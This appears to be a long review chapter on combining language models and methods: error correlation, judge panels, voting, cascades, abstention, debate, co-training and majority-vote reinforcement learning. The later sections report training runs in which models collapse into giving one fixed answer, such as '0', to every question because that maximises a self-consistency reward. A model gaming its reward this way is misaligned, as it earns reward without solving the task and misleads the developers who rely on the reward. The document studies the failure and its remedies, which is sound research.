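Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, applied this to Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Fifteen models answered 529 questions hundreds of times each. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates from different models would be worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 30 / 18.14 = 1.65 independent ones. For repeated estimates from one model, the correlation was 0.906 and the result is 1.10. More models would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.591 the number can never exceed 1/0.591 = 1.69. (The figure for 30 different models is a calculation, since there were only 15.)

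Every model tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. This tendency explained only about 17% of the error that a typical model repeated on the same question. Combining 30 estimates from one model reduced the error by 1.7% in the median case. Combining estimates from five similarly accurate models reduced it by 6.6% compared with combining each model's estimates separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than combining estimates from only the most accurate model. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger models might behave differently.

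Spiro reported even higher correlations for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

That figure is misleading, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors include the same outcome, which makes the errors correlated. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities completely at random would have an error correlation of 0.75. A better sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts can't remove the bias.

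*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. This estimate has a similar problem because it is based on the correlation between the models' answers, so agreeing on correct answers lowers it just as making the same mistakes does.

### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and sometimes train other models on the verdicts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how much evidence agreement among such judges provides. Their main panel used five small models with two prompts each, making ten judges. One prompt asked for a direct comparison, and the other had the model rate the answers before comparing them. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges provided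 about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as they were among three Gemini models. Strong and weak judges shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07.

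A mixed panel doesn't always give the best verdicts. A panel of six strong judges and five weak ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, while the vote of those three was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%. The effective number of judges measures how much information the votes contain, but accuracy also depends on which judges are voting.

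The main panel also allows a rough comparison between changing the model and changing the method, and neither was reliably better at making errors less correlated. On the first dataset, the correlation between errors from one model using both prompts was 0.08 lower than the correlation between errors from different models. On another dataset, it was 0.19 higher.

Counting correlated votes as independent can make a small difference between two systems look certain. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference, but one that counted each question once did not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that in another panel, adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit, and no way of weighting the votes made up for the correlation.

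Using a single model as the judge has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues marked other models against one model's answers. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, which lost marks whenever they were right and the judge was wrong.

### Which questions suit a panel

Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when there are few wrong answers to choose from, as there were for the judges. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked models from the GPT-4.1 family questions from AIME and four-option questions from GPQA, 50 times each. Agreement among a model's repeated answers was a better guide to correctness on AIME than on GPQA in all six comparisons. A smaller test compared different models and found that GPT and two Claude models also chose the same wrong GPQA options more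 often than chance would predict.

Fixed options have an advantage too, because they make it less likely that every model will be wrong. When Chen asked the same GPQA questions with and without the options, every model failed on 12.7% of the questions without them but on hardly any with them, presumably because at least one model will usually pick the right option, even by luck. But when all the models fail on an open-ended question, their wrong answers may at least differ.

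Whether models make the same mistakes also depends on the task. Slips in a long calculation tend to differ from model to model, while questions about law or unfamiliar quantities depend more on facts and assumptions, which models may have learned from the same sources. Shared mistakes also seem to be a risk when models sort documents into categories. In one of the datasets in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), an average of 52% of the documents misclassified by at least one of two models were misclassified by both. That figure would have been about 13% if their errors had been unrelated.

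Fermi questions show why a change of method has to address the part of the task that goes wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in an estimate and left the multiplication to a calculator. The errors grew considerably because the models had chosen poor factors, and the product of several bad guesses can be further off than a single guess. Giving each model a different template for breaking the problem down reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of prompts they had tried.

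## What a system does when its methods disagree

If two methods give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose two methods are each right 80% of the time, fail independently, and give the same wrong answer in 10% of the cases where both fail. They disagree on 35.6% of problems. In those cases, each method is right about 45% of the time, and both are wrong the remaining 10% or so.

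A system that always trusts method A when methods A and B disagree gains no accuracy from B, because its final answers are the same as A's. To do better, it needs more information, such as a third answer, a record of which method suits which problems, or the judgement of another solver. Otherwise, it can decline to answer.

### Voting, or trusting the better method

A majority vote needs at least three answers, and it fails on problems that suit only one of the methods. *Plan, Verify and Switch* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on word problems, which it solved in prose, as programs and as systems of linear equations. On a set of algebra problems, the equations were right 82.3% of the time and the programs only 62.5%. A vote among the three methods scored 79.7%, lower than the equations alone.

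Giving more weight to confident answers may help a little. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighted votes did slightly better than equal ones, but only after the researchers had calibrated the models' stated confidence.

Trusting the better method requires an estimate of each method's accuracy on the type of problem at hand. On school problems with very large numbers, for example, GPT-3.5's programs were right 61.8% of the time and its prose solutions 42.4%. But a model may not be able to predict from the question which method will work. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-3.5 choose between a program and equations before solving each GSM8K problem, it scored 74.5%, but it would have scored 77.2% by writing a program every time.

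### Trying another method

Liu and colleagues' full system, called XoT, tests each answer and switches to another method if the answer fails:

1. The model picks the most promising method it hasn't yet tried and solves the problem.
2. If the program or the equations don't run, the system rejects the solution.
3. If they do run, the model writes a test of whether the answer meets the conditions in the question, and a computer runs the test. The model sees the calculated values but not the working, which makes it less likely to repeat the same reasoning.
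4. If the answer fails the test, the system goes back to the first step.

XoT averaged 84.6% over nine sets of problems, compared with 79.1% for prose alone and 82.6% for a vote among the three methods. It used about 17% less computation than the vote because it often stopped after one method. With perfect detection of wrong answers, it would have scored 91.3%.

The test is therefore the weak point. On GSM8K, a system that only checked whether a program ran would have accepted 89.5% of the wrong answers from programs. The added test reduced this to 41.0%, but also rejected 16.5% of the right answers. Rejecting a right answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one, since another method may still solve the problem. However, XoT has no test for prose solutions, so if the program and the equations both fail, it returns the prose answer unchecked.

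Switching methods helped XoT more than retrying the same one. It scored 82.7% on GSM8K when it could switch, compared with 78.4% when it could only write programs, with up to three tries. But XoT never compares two answers, so it fits Minsky's idea of having another method to turn to better than it fits cross-checking.

### Asking a model to choose

In *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (2023), Zhao, Xie and colleagues had a model solve each problem once in prose and once as a program. If the answers differed, the researchers gave it both solutions as options in a multiple-choice question, and it picked one and briefly explained why. The prompt included examples in which the researchers had planted an error in one of the solutions. The table shows the results on GSM8K. The last column covers only the problems on which exactly one answer was right.

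| Model | Prose | Program | Model's choice | Perfect choice | Picked the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT | 80.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 72.6% |

ChatGPT was a poor judge. Based on the other columns, always picking the prose answer would have been right about 54% of the time, not far below ChatGPT's 60.4%. GPT-4 was right 72.6% of the time, compared with about 55% for the same rule, so it had some ability to spot the faulty solution.

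The order of the options also affected the choice. Codex picked the prose solution 72% of the time when it came first and 17% of the time when it came second. With prose first, Codex's overall score fell to 69.9%, lower than with programs alone. ChatGPT picked prose more often in either position.

Even a poor judge can improve accuracy if it chooses well where the choice matters. Zhao and colleagues derived a formula for the gain over using method A alone:

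gain = mean of D × (ρ − w)

For each problem, D is the difference between the two methods' chances of being right, and ρ is the probability that the judge picks the better method. The value of w is 1 if A is the better method for that problem and 0 if B is.

For example, suppose B is better by 50 percentage points on a tenth of problems, and the judge picks B on 90% of them. This raises accuracy by 4.5 points compared with always using A. On the other problems, A is better by only 2 points, and the judge wrongly picks B 80% of the time, which lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. The judge picks the better method on just 27% of problems, yet overall accuracy is about 3 points higher than with A alone.

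The formula also shows why the two methods should differ. If they are nearly the same, D is small on every problem and even a good judge adds little. When ChatGPT chose between two prose solutions produced at different temperatures, accuracy didn't improve.

A stronger model was better at choosing between ChatGPT's prose and Codex's programs. The score was 84.4% when GPT-4 chose, compared with 81.2% when ChatGPT chose. But GPT-4 scored 94.6% when it solved the problems itself, so a stronger model is probably better used to solve the problems than to choose between other models' answers.

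### Passing the problem to a stronger solver

A cascade gives each problem to a cheap model first and passes it to an expensive one only when the cheap model seems unreliable. Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning*, used disagreement between methods to decide when to pass a problem on. GPT-3.5 wrote several prose solutions and several programs. The system accepted the most common answer from the prose solutions if it matched the most common answer from the programs. Otherwise, it sent the problem to GPT-4, which cost 30 times as much per output token.

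This rule and three similar ones that mixed prose and programs scored about 92.9% over six sets of problems. GPT-4 alone scored 93.1%, but the cascades cost 40% as much. A cascade that used two sets of worked examples but only prose solutions scored 92.4% at 57% of GPT-4's cost. On hard questions, GPT-3.5 often gave the same wrong answer when the examples changed, but a different answer when it wrote a program.

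The cheap model has to be good enough that its answers often agree. When Yue and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 13B, the cascade worked on questions about dates but did poorly on GSM8K and on questions about cause and effect. The small model rarely gave consistent answers to those, so the cascade could accept few of them.

Yue and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4 the two conflicting answers as hints. This helped slightly on the date questions but greatly reduced accuracy on the other two sets they tested, so it seems better to let the stronger solver start afresh. The cascade also never sends the stronger solver a problem where prose and program agree on a wrong answer.

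More recent cascades compare different models instead of different methods. Liu accepted an answer if two cheap models agreed and otherwise consulted the full panel of four models described in the previous section. This matched the full panel's accuracy on every test, at an average cost close to that of the cheap pair. Adding a third cheap model brought no further benefit. The cascade also makes the errors that the panel's models share, so matching the panel is reassuring only where the panel is reliable.

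Cascades of more than two models seem to add little accuracy. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found that two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than picking a single model. Allowing more than two models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the others.

According to *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), earlier work found that agreement is a less useful signal for passing a problem to a stronger model on short factual questions that the cheap model often gets wrong. On those questions, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words were a better guide. Repeated sampling also makes the cheap model cost more on every question, including those that go to the strong model anyway. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes saving some of this cost by having the cheap model estimate its chance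 of success while it is still writing, so that it can hand the question over partway through.

### Declining to answer

If no stronger solver is available, or the stakes are high, a system can abstain and leave the problem to a person. It needs to know how likely an answer is to be wrong and how bad a mistake would be to decide when to do this. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as having a person review it, the system should refer any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Agreement between methods may not meet that standard. On the FOLIO logic problems, when GPT-4's reasoning in prose agreed with the theorem prover, the answer was wrong between 8% and 13% of the time.

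Abstaining trades coverage, the share of questions a system answers, for accuracy on the questions it does answer. Judging a system requires both figures, but *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) omits the accuracy of the results its system accepted. Two models solved each problem, and a third accepted the result only if it judged that both had reached the same correct conclusion. The system accepted 47.4% of the results. The paper treats the similarity between this figure and a single model's 48.7% accuracy as a sign that the filter works, but the similarity doesn't show how many of the accepted results were correct.

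The figures don't support that conclusion, because the paper doesn't report how many of the accepted answers were right. A filter that accepted 47.4% of answers at random would look just as good on these figures. The single model was wrong 51.3% of the time, so in principle every accepted answer could have been wrong. The paper's recommendation to use agreement as a filter before human review is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how much a reviewer could rely on the filter.

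*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how accuracy changes for 15 pairs of models as the system abstains on more of the doubtful questions. For its most useful signal, the second model reads the first model's answer, and the system measures how unlikely the text is according to the second model. The second model doesn't need to produce its own solution. A single model can also be trained to abstain when its own answers look doubtful. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), this training produced about seven useful corrections for every correct answer it lost.

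### Keeping track of where a value came from

Someone given a disputed answer will want to know what the conflicting methods relied on. *The Art of the Propagator* (Radul and Sussman, 2009) describes a way of programming that records this. Many small programs, called propagators, can add information to the same storage place, called a cell, whereas a stored value in most programming languages has one source. The cell combines the information it receives.

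Their main example is measuring the height of a building with a barometer. One method is to drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall. The height is h = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. If g is between 9.789 and 9.832 metres per second squared and the fall takes between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds, then:

lowest height = ½ × 9.789 × 2.9² = 41.163 metres

highest height = ½ × 9.832 × 3.1² = 47.243 metres

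Another method uses shadows. The building's height divided by the length of its shadow equals the barometer's height divided by the length of its own shadow. The building's shadow is between 54.9 and 55.1 metres long, the barometer is between 0.30 and 0.32 metres tall, and its shadow is between 0.36 and 0.37 metres long. This gives:

lowest height = 54.9 × 0.30 / 0.37 = 44.514 metres

highest height = 55.1 × 0.32 / 0.36 = 48.978 metres

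If both ranges contain the true height, it must lie where they overlap, between 44.514 and 47.243 metres. The lower limit comes from the shadows and the upper limit from the fall. The overlap is 2.7 metres wide, compared with 6.1 for the fall and 4.5 for the shadows.

The system can also use the height estimate to refine its original measurements. If the building is at least 44.514 metres tall, the barometer can't have reached the ground in 2.9 seconds, so the system narrows the range for the fall time to between 3.0091 and 3.1 seconds.

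The system stores each value with a list of its premises, which in this example are the measurements and reports it depends on. Suppose the building's superintendent says it is exactly 45 metres tall, which fits both measurements. Then someone compares the air pressure on the roof and on the ground, which gives a height between 46 and 50 metres. The superintendent's figure is outside this range, so the system reports a contradiction and names the superintendent and the pressure reading as its sources.

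The system can't determine whether the superintendent's figure or the pressure reading is wrong, but it can work out what follows from rejecting either one. Without the superintendent's figure, the height is between 46 and 47.243 metres, and the upper limit depends on the timed fall. Without the pressure reading, the height is 45 metres. The system keeps its earlier results, so the user can switch between these possibilities without starting again.

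When one of the conflicting premises is only a guess, the system can drop it automatically. Radul and Sussman used this to solve a puzzle about which of five floors each of five people lives on. Because the system recorded which guesses had caused each contradiction, it reached only 63 dead ends, while a simple search would have examined 582 arrangements.

The record of premises can also show that two methods aren't independent. If the fall and the shadows both relied on the same faulty tape measure, the tape measure would be listed as a premise of both results. A similar record would have shown that a dozen tables of logarithms all came from Vlacq. But the record contains only the premises that someone has listed. If everyone had measured the wrong building, the ranges might still overlap.

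Taking the overlap also assumes that every range contains the truth. This is reasonable for careful measurements with known limits, but people's ranges are often much too narrow, as they were in the experiment on animal facts. Overlaps between such ranges would often be empty or wrong.

In *Revised Report on the Propagator Model*, Radul and Sussman say they wanted to make programs easier to revise. Programmers often commit early to one strategy and find that changing it later takes too much work. If several methods can feed the same cell, a programmer can add a new one without removing the old.

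### Whether solvers should discuss their answers

Another option is a debate, in which several language models answer separately, read one another's solutions, revise their answers over one or more rounds, and usually vote at the end. Reading a better argument may help a model find its own mistake, but the model may also abandon a right answer to match the others, as a nurse who sees a colleague's figure before double-checking it might go along with it.

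*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on their first answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
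| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote did better, although the debates used several times as many answers. For Qwen, however, the whole difference comes from a test of plain arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two-round debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote was still ahead by about 2.5 points with the arithmetic test excluded.

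Choi and colleagues explained this with a model of how opinions spread. Suppose a solver gives the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong one a weight of 2, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. On average, this adds 3 to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one, making the weights 6 and 4, so the solver is still right 60% of the time. Any one debate may raise or lower its chance of being right, but the average chance stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

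Discussion can make the final vote less accurate even if it doesn't make the average solver less accurate. If five independent solvers are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority is right 68% of the time. If they instead discuss each question until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is also right only 60% of the time, because it always matches each solver's answer.

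The martingale argument assumes that solvers count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it leaves out the main way discussion should help. It shows that social pressure alone doesn't bring a group closer to the truth, but leaves open whether good arguments can. Still, the average accuracy of the five copies barely changed from round to round, so their arguments can't have helped much.

Choi and colleagues tried two rules to stop the copies from abandoning right answers. In one, a copy kept its answer if that answer had matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, a copy adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With two rounds, each rule raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76.3%, still slightly below the simple vote's result.

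Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made a fairer comparison with 23 small models. They compared debates, in which three copies of a model produced nine answers over three rounds, with votes over nine separate answers. On four tests, the debates averaged 84.4% and the votes 84.8%, compared with 80.4% for a single answer. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens because the copies read one another's solutions.

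The debates changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. When most of the first answers were wrong, teams of different models still reached the right answer 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But a vote over more separate answers from the same mixture of models did about one percentage point better than debate. Extra answers can also outvote a mistake, and they remain independent of one another.

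Other recent comparisons had mostly similar results. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three models answered hard general-knowledge questions at least as accurately by revising their own solutions alone as by debating. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points with equal computing power, a difference within the margin of error. In the same study, a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate than any arrangement of 8-billion-parameter models.

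The best evidence for debate comes from versions that change how the models influence one another. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds a memory of earlier problems and gives more weight to confident answers. With three models, this method scored higher on average than a vote over nine answers, which used the same number of calls. It also helped on questions where most of the models began with a wrong answer, which a vote can't correct. Ferreira and colleagues report that earlier research found the clearest benefits when debaters had information that the judge lacked. Copies of one model given the same question have no such information.

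A system can keep its first answers independent by collecting them separately and starting a discussion only if they conflict. It is harder to predict when the discussion will help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to do this using three separate answers to each problem. This method could identify problems where a debate would do no harm, but not those where it would improve the answer.

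## Training a model to agree across methods

When two methods give the same answer to a question that nobody has marked, developers can also treat that answer as correct and train a model on it. This saves the cost of marking, but if the shared answer is wrong, training on it can make the methods more likely to agree on other wrong answers.

### Two classifiers that label data for each other

The idea predates language models. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted a program to recognize the home pages of university courses. Labelled examples were slow to produce because someone had to read each page, whereas unlabelled pages were easy to collect. They noticed that a page offers two kinds of evidence, or "views": the words on the page and the words in other pages' links to it.

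Their method, called co-training, starts with 12 labelled pages, three of which are course pages. It works as follows:

1. One classifier learns from the words on the labelled pages, and another learns from the words in the links to them.
2. Each classifier looks through a pool of 75 unlabelled pages. It labels the one page it is most confident is a course page and the three it is most confident are not.
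3. These pages join the labelled set, new pages refill the pool, and both classifiers train again.

After 30 rounds, the classifiers had added as many as 240 pages to the original 12. Blum and Mitchell then tested them on 263 other pages and repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the data. The table gives each classifier's average error rate.

| Training | Words on the page | Words in links | Both combined |
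|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training more than halved the combined classifier's error, but the link classifier improved much less, perhaps because links contain few words. A program that always answered "no" would have been wrong 22% of the time. The experiment covered a single task with about a thousand pages, and Blum and Mitchell called for more experiments.

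They also proved that co-training works under two assumptions. The first is that each view alone is enough to classify a page correctly. The correct rule for page words and the correct rule for link words then always agree, so unlabelled pages can rule out any pair of rules that disagree about them.

The second assumption is that the views are independent given the label. Among course pages, the words in a link must not help predict the words on the page, and the same must hold among non-course pages. The link classifier's mistakes then act like random noise in the page classifier's training labels, and the page classifier can learn despite them.

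For example, suppose half of all pages are course pages, and the link classifier is right 60% of the time on either kind. The word "homework" appears on 50% of course pages and 10% of other pages. Among the pages that the link classifier labels as course pages, "homework" appears on 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. Among the rest, it appears on 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. With enough pages, the page classifier can learn that the word is a sign of a course page, even though 40% of the labels it learns from are wrong.

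This fails if the mistakes have a pattern. If the link classifier tends to mistake seminar pages for course pages, the page classifier will learn that "seminar" is a sign of a course page, and the two will agree on the error. If the two views are identical, one classifier's labels may give the other no new information. Independence between the views seemed fairly plausible for web pages, since different people usually write a page and the links to it. But Blum and Mitchell admitted that their theorem made independence look less plausible, because it implied that so much could be learned from so few labels.

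### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. To train a model in mathematics, developers usually have it write many solutions to a problem and reward those whose final answer matches a known one. In 2025, two groups replaced the known answer with the model's own majority answer. This method uses self-consistency as the training signal, so it doesn't need problems with known answers.

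Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers. For each question, it wrote 64 solutions, and the most common answer became the label. Training then used 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right before and after training. (AMC is another American mathematics competition.)

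| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Training on one test also improved the model's scores on the others, so it hadn't just settled on answers to particular questions. On MATH-500, it improved almost as fast as when it trained on the same questions with the correct answers. Some of the gain may have come from better presentation. A smaller model's solutions to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 600, and any solution over the 3,072-token limit would have been cut off before giving an answer.

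The results on AIME are surprising because the majority answer was at first right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. Suppose the right answer is 8, and ten solutions give 3, 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 8. The majority answer, 3, becomes the label. Although this label is wrong, seven of the nine wrong answers differ from it and so correctly receive no reward.

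The 92% figure overstates how good the signal was. The model was right only about 13% of the time, so a rule that never gave a reward would have been correct about 87% of the time. In the example, the only solutions that earn a reward are wrong. A more likely explanation is that correct labels reinforced habits that helped on many questions, while wrong labels pushed the model in no consistent direction.

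### How a wrong majority grows

Wrong labels do more harm when the wrong answers match. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. In ten typical solutions, the wrong answer wins the vote six to four, so the six wrong solutions each get a reward of 1 and the four right ones get 0.

Zuo and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, which compares each reward with the others for the same question:

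advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Here the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. The wrong solutions have an advantage of 0.4 / 0.49 = +0.82, and the right ones have −0.6 / 0.49 = −1.22. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

The size of each change depends on the settings. If every round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, the share of wrong answers rises from 60% to 69%, 77% and 84% in the first three rounds, and to 99% after ten. The right answer could still win an early vote by luck, but with 64 solutions the wrong one wins about 93% of the time in the first round and more often after that. Eventually every solution gives the same answer, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from the question.

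The overall score can rise while this happens. Suppose a test also contains twice as many questions on which the right answer has the 60% share. Training would raise the model's average from 53% to about 67%, because it would score close to 100% on two thirds of the questions and close to 0% on the rest. A majority vote would have scored the same without any training. To do better than the original vote, the model has to learn something from one question that helps on another. Zuo and colleagues found that a small model's average accuracy on AMC after training was more than 20 percentage points above its original voting accuracy.

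Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only when its support is strong, and adding labels for answers the model should avoid. That should help when a weak majority is wrong, but not when nearly all the solutions share the error. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), the field still lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

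### The same answer to every question

A longer run can end in a more drastic failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, using the majority answer among 32 solutions to each problem. They tested it on other problems from AIME and AMC. For two of the training sets, training on majority answers worked about as well as training on known answers.

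The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 problems, mostly from competitions. The model improved as fast as one trained on known answers until somewhere between 400 and 600 steps, when its accuracy collapsed and its reward shot up. The researchers read its solutions and found what looked like random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

A model that answers "0" to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because all its solutions match the majority answer. The reward was a good guide to correctness only while the model was still working through the problems. Training on the MATH problems for more than two full passes led to a similar collapse.

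Accuracy didn't collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each of so few questions, after which the training signal disappears. With a large set, the model keeps meeting questions it hasn't settled, so it can gain more reward by learning to give the same answer to every question. The small size of their test sets may explain why Zuo and colleagues saw large gains without the same collapse.

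Three remedies helped:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy on different tests peaked at about the same step, so 1% of the DAPO problems, with known answers, was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixed labels.** The original model voted on every problem before training, and those labels never changed. Training was much more stable and did about as well as with changing labels.
- **Easier problems.** Training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and brought the model close to the level it reached with known answers on the whole set. The researchers could pick out easy problems by how strongly the original model's solutions agreed, without marking any.

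Fixed labels remove the incentive to collapse, because always answering "0" earns no reward when the stored label is 142. But if the original model's majority answer was wrong, the label is wrong too, and the labels don't improve as the model does.

### Taking the label from another version of the question

A reworded question might serve as a second view for majority voting, as links did for web pages. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase each training question. The model in training then answered each version eight times. The majority answer to the rephrased question became the label for the original, and vice versa.

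They also tried taking the labels from a "teacher", a slowly changing average of the model's earlier versions. Each update averaged the teacher's old settings with the current model's, giving the old settings at least 99% of the weight. A third design used both the teacher and the rephrased questions. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on two sets of problems.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B, trained on MATH | Llama 3.2 3B, trained on MATH | Qwen3-8B, trained on DAPO | Llama 3.2 3B, trained on DAPO |
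|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 39.2% | 72.4% | 39.2% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 47.0% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Vote on the same question | 79.8% | 46.8% | 78.6% | 42.8% |
| Vote on the other version | 81.2% | 50.2% | 78.4% | 46.0% |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 80.8% | 49.8% | 80.6% | 49.8% |
| Teacher's vote on the other version | 81.4% | 51.6% | 81.6% | 48.6% |

Exchanging labels between the two versions helped in three of the four cases, though some of the gain came from having twice as many questions. When Qwen3-8B trained on both versions of the MATH problems but each version kept its own label, it scored 80.2%, between its scores with the ordinary vote and with the exchange. Llama scored 48.0% in the same setup.

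Exchanging labels between original and rephrased questions kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO, where it collapsed, while the slow teacher kept it stable on both. Zhang and colleagues think the MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. With exchanged labels, the same model answers both versions of a question, so it can earn the full reward by answering "0" to everything, because the labels match. With the slow teacher, a model that suddenly switches to "0" earns nothing until the teacher also answers "0". The teacher could presumably drift to that answer eventually, but it didn't in these runs.

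One of their examples shows that a collapsed answer may reveal little about the reasoning before it. The question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a fraction in its simplest form. A model trained on the ordinary vote correctly works out that the fraction is 109/33 and the sum is 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer. Training had compared only final answers, not the reasoning that led to them.

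### Using a program to check the votes

Liao and colleagues used programs to help determine the reward. After the model writes its prose solutions, a second language model turns each one into a Python program, and a computer runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. The answer with the most votes becomes the label.

In the earlier example, six wrong solutions outvoted four right ones. Suppose the programs match three of the right solutions but only one of the wrong ones, and each matched solution counts as three votes. The right answer then gets 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 votes and the wrong one gets 3 + 5 = 8, so training rewards the right answer.

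This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with ordinary voting to 20.8%, and its score on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 74.6%. Scores improved for all five models on all three tests, usually by one to five percentage points. The gain on MATH-500 came mainly from harder problems. It was 0.2 points at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 2.0 at the hardest.

The second model writes the program from the prose, so the program is not an independent solution. It can expose an arithmetic slip, but if six solutions misread the question in the same way, their programs will probably confirm all six. The shared errors that Saparkhan and colleagues reported were of this kind, even though their model wrote its programs separately. Liao and colleagues also trained on small test sets, and Shafayat and colleagues had seen no loss of accuracy on one such set, AIME, even with ordinary voting.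 The gains therefore show that programs improve the labels, but not whether they would prevent a collapse in a long training run on many problems.

### Learning prose, code and truth tables together

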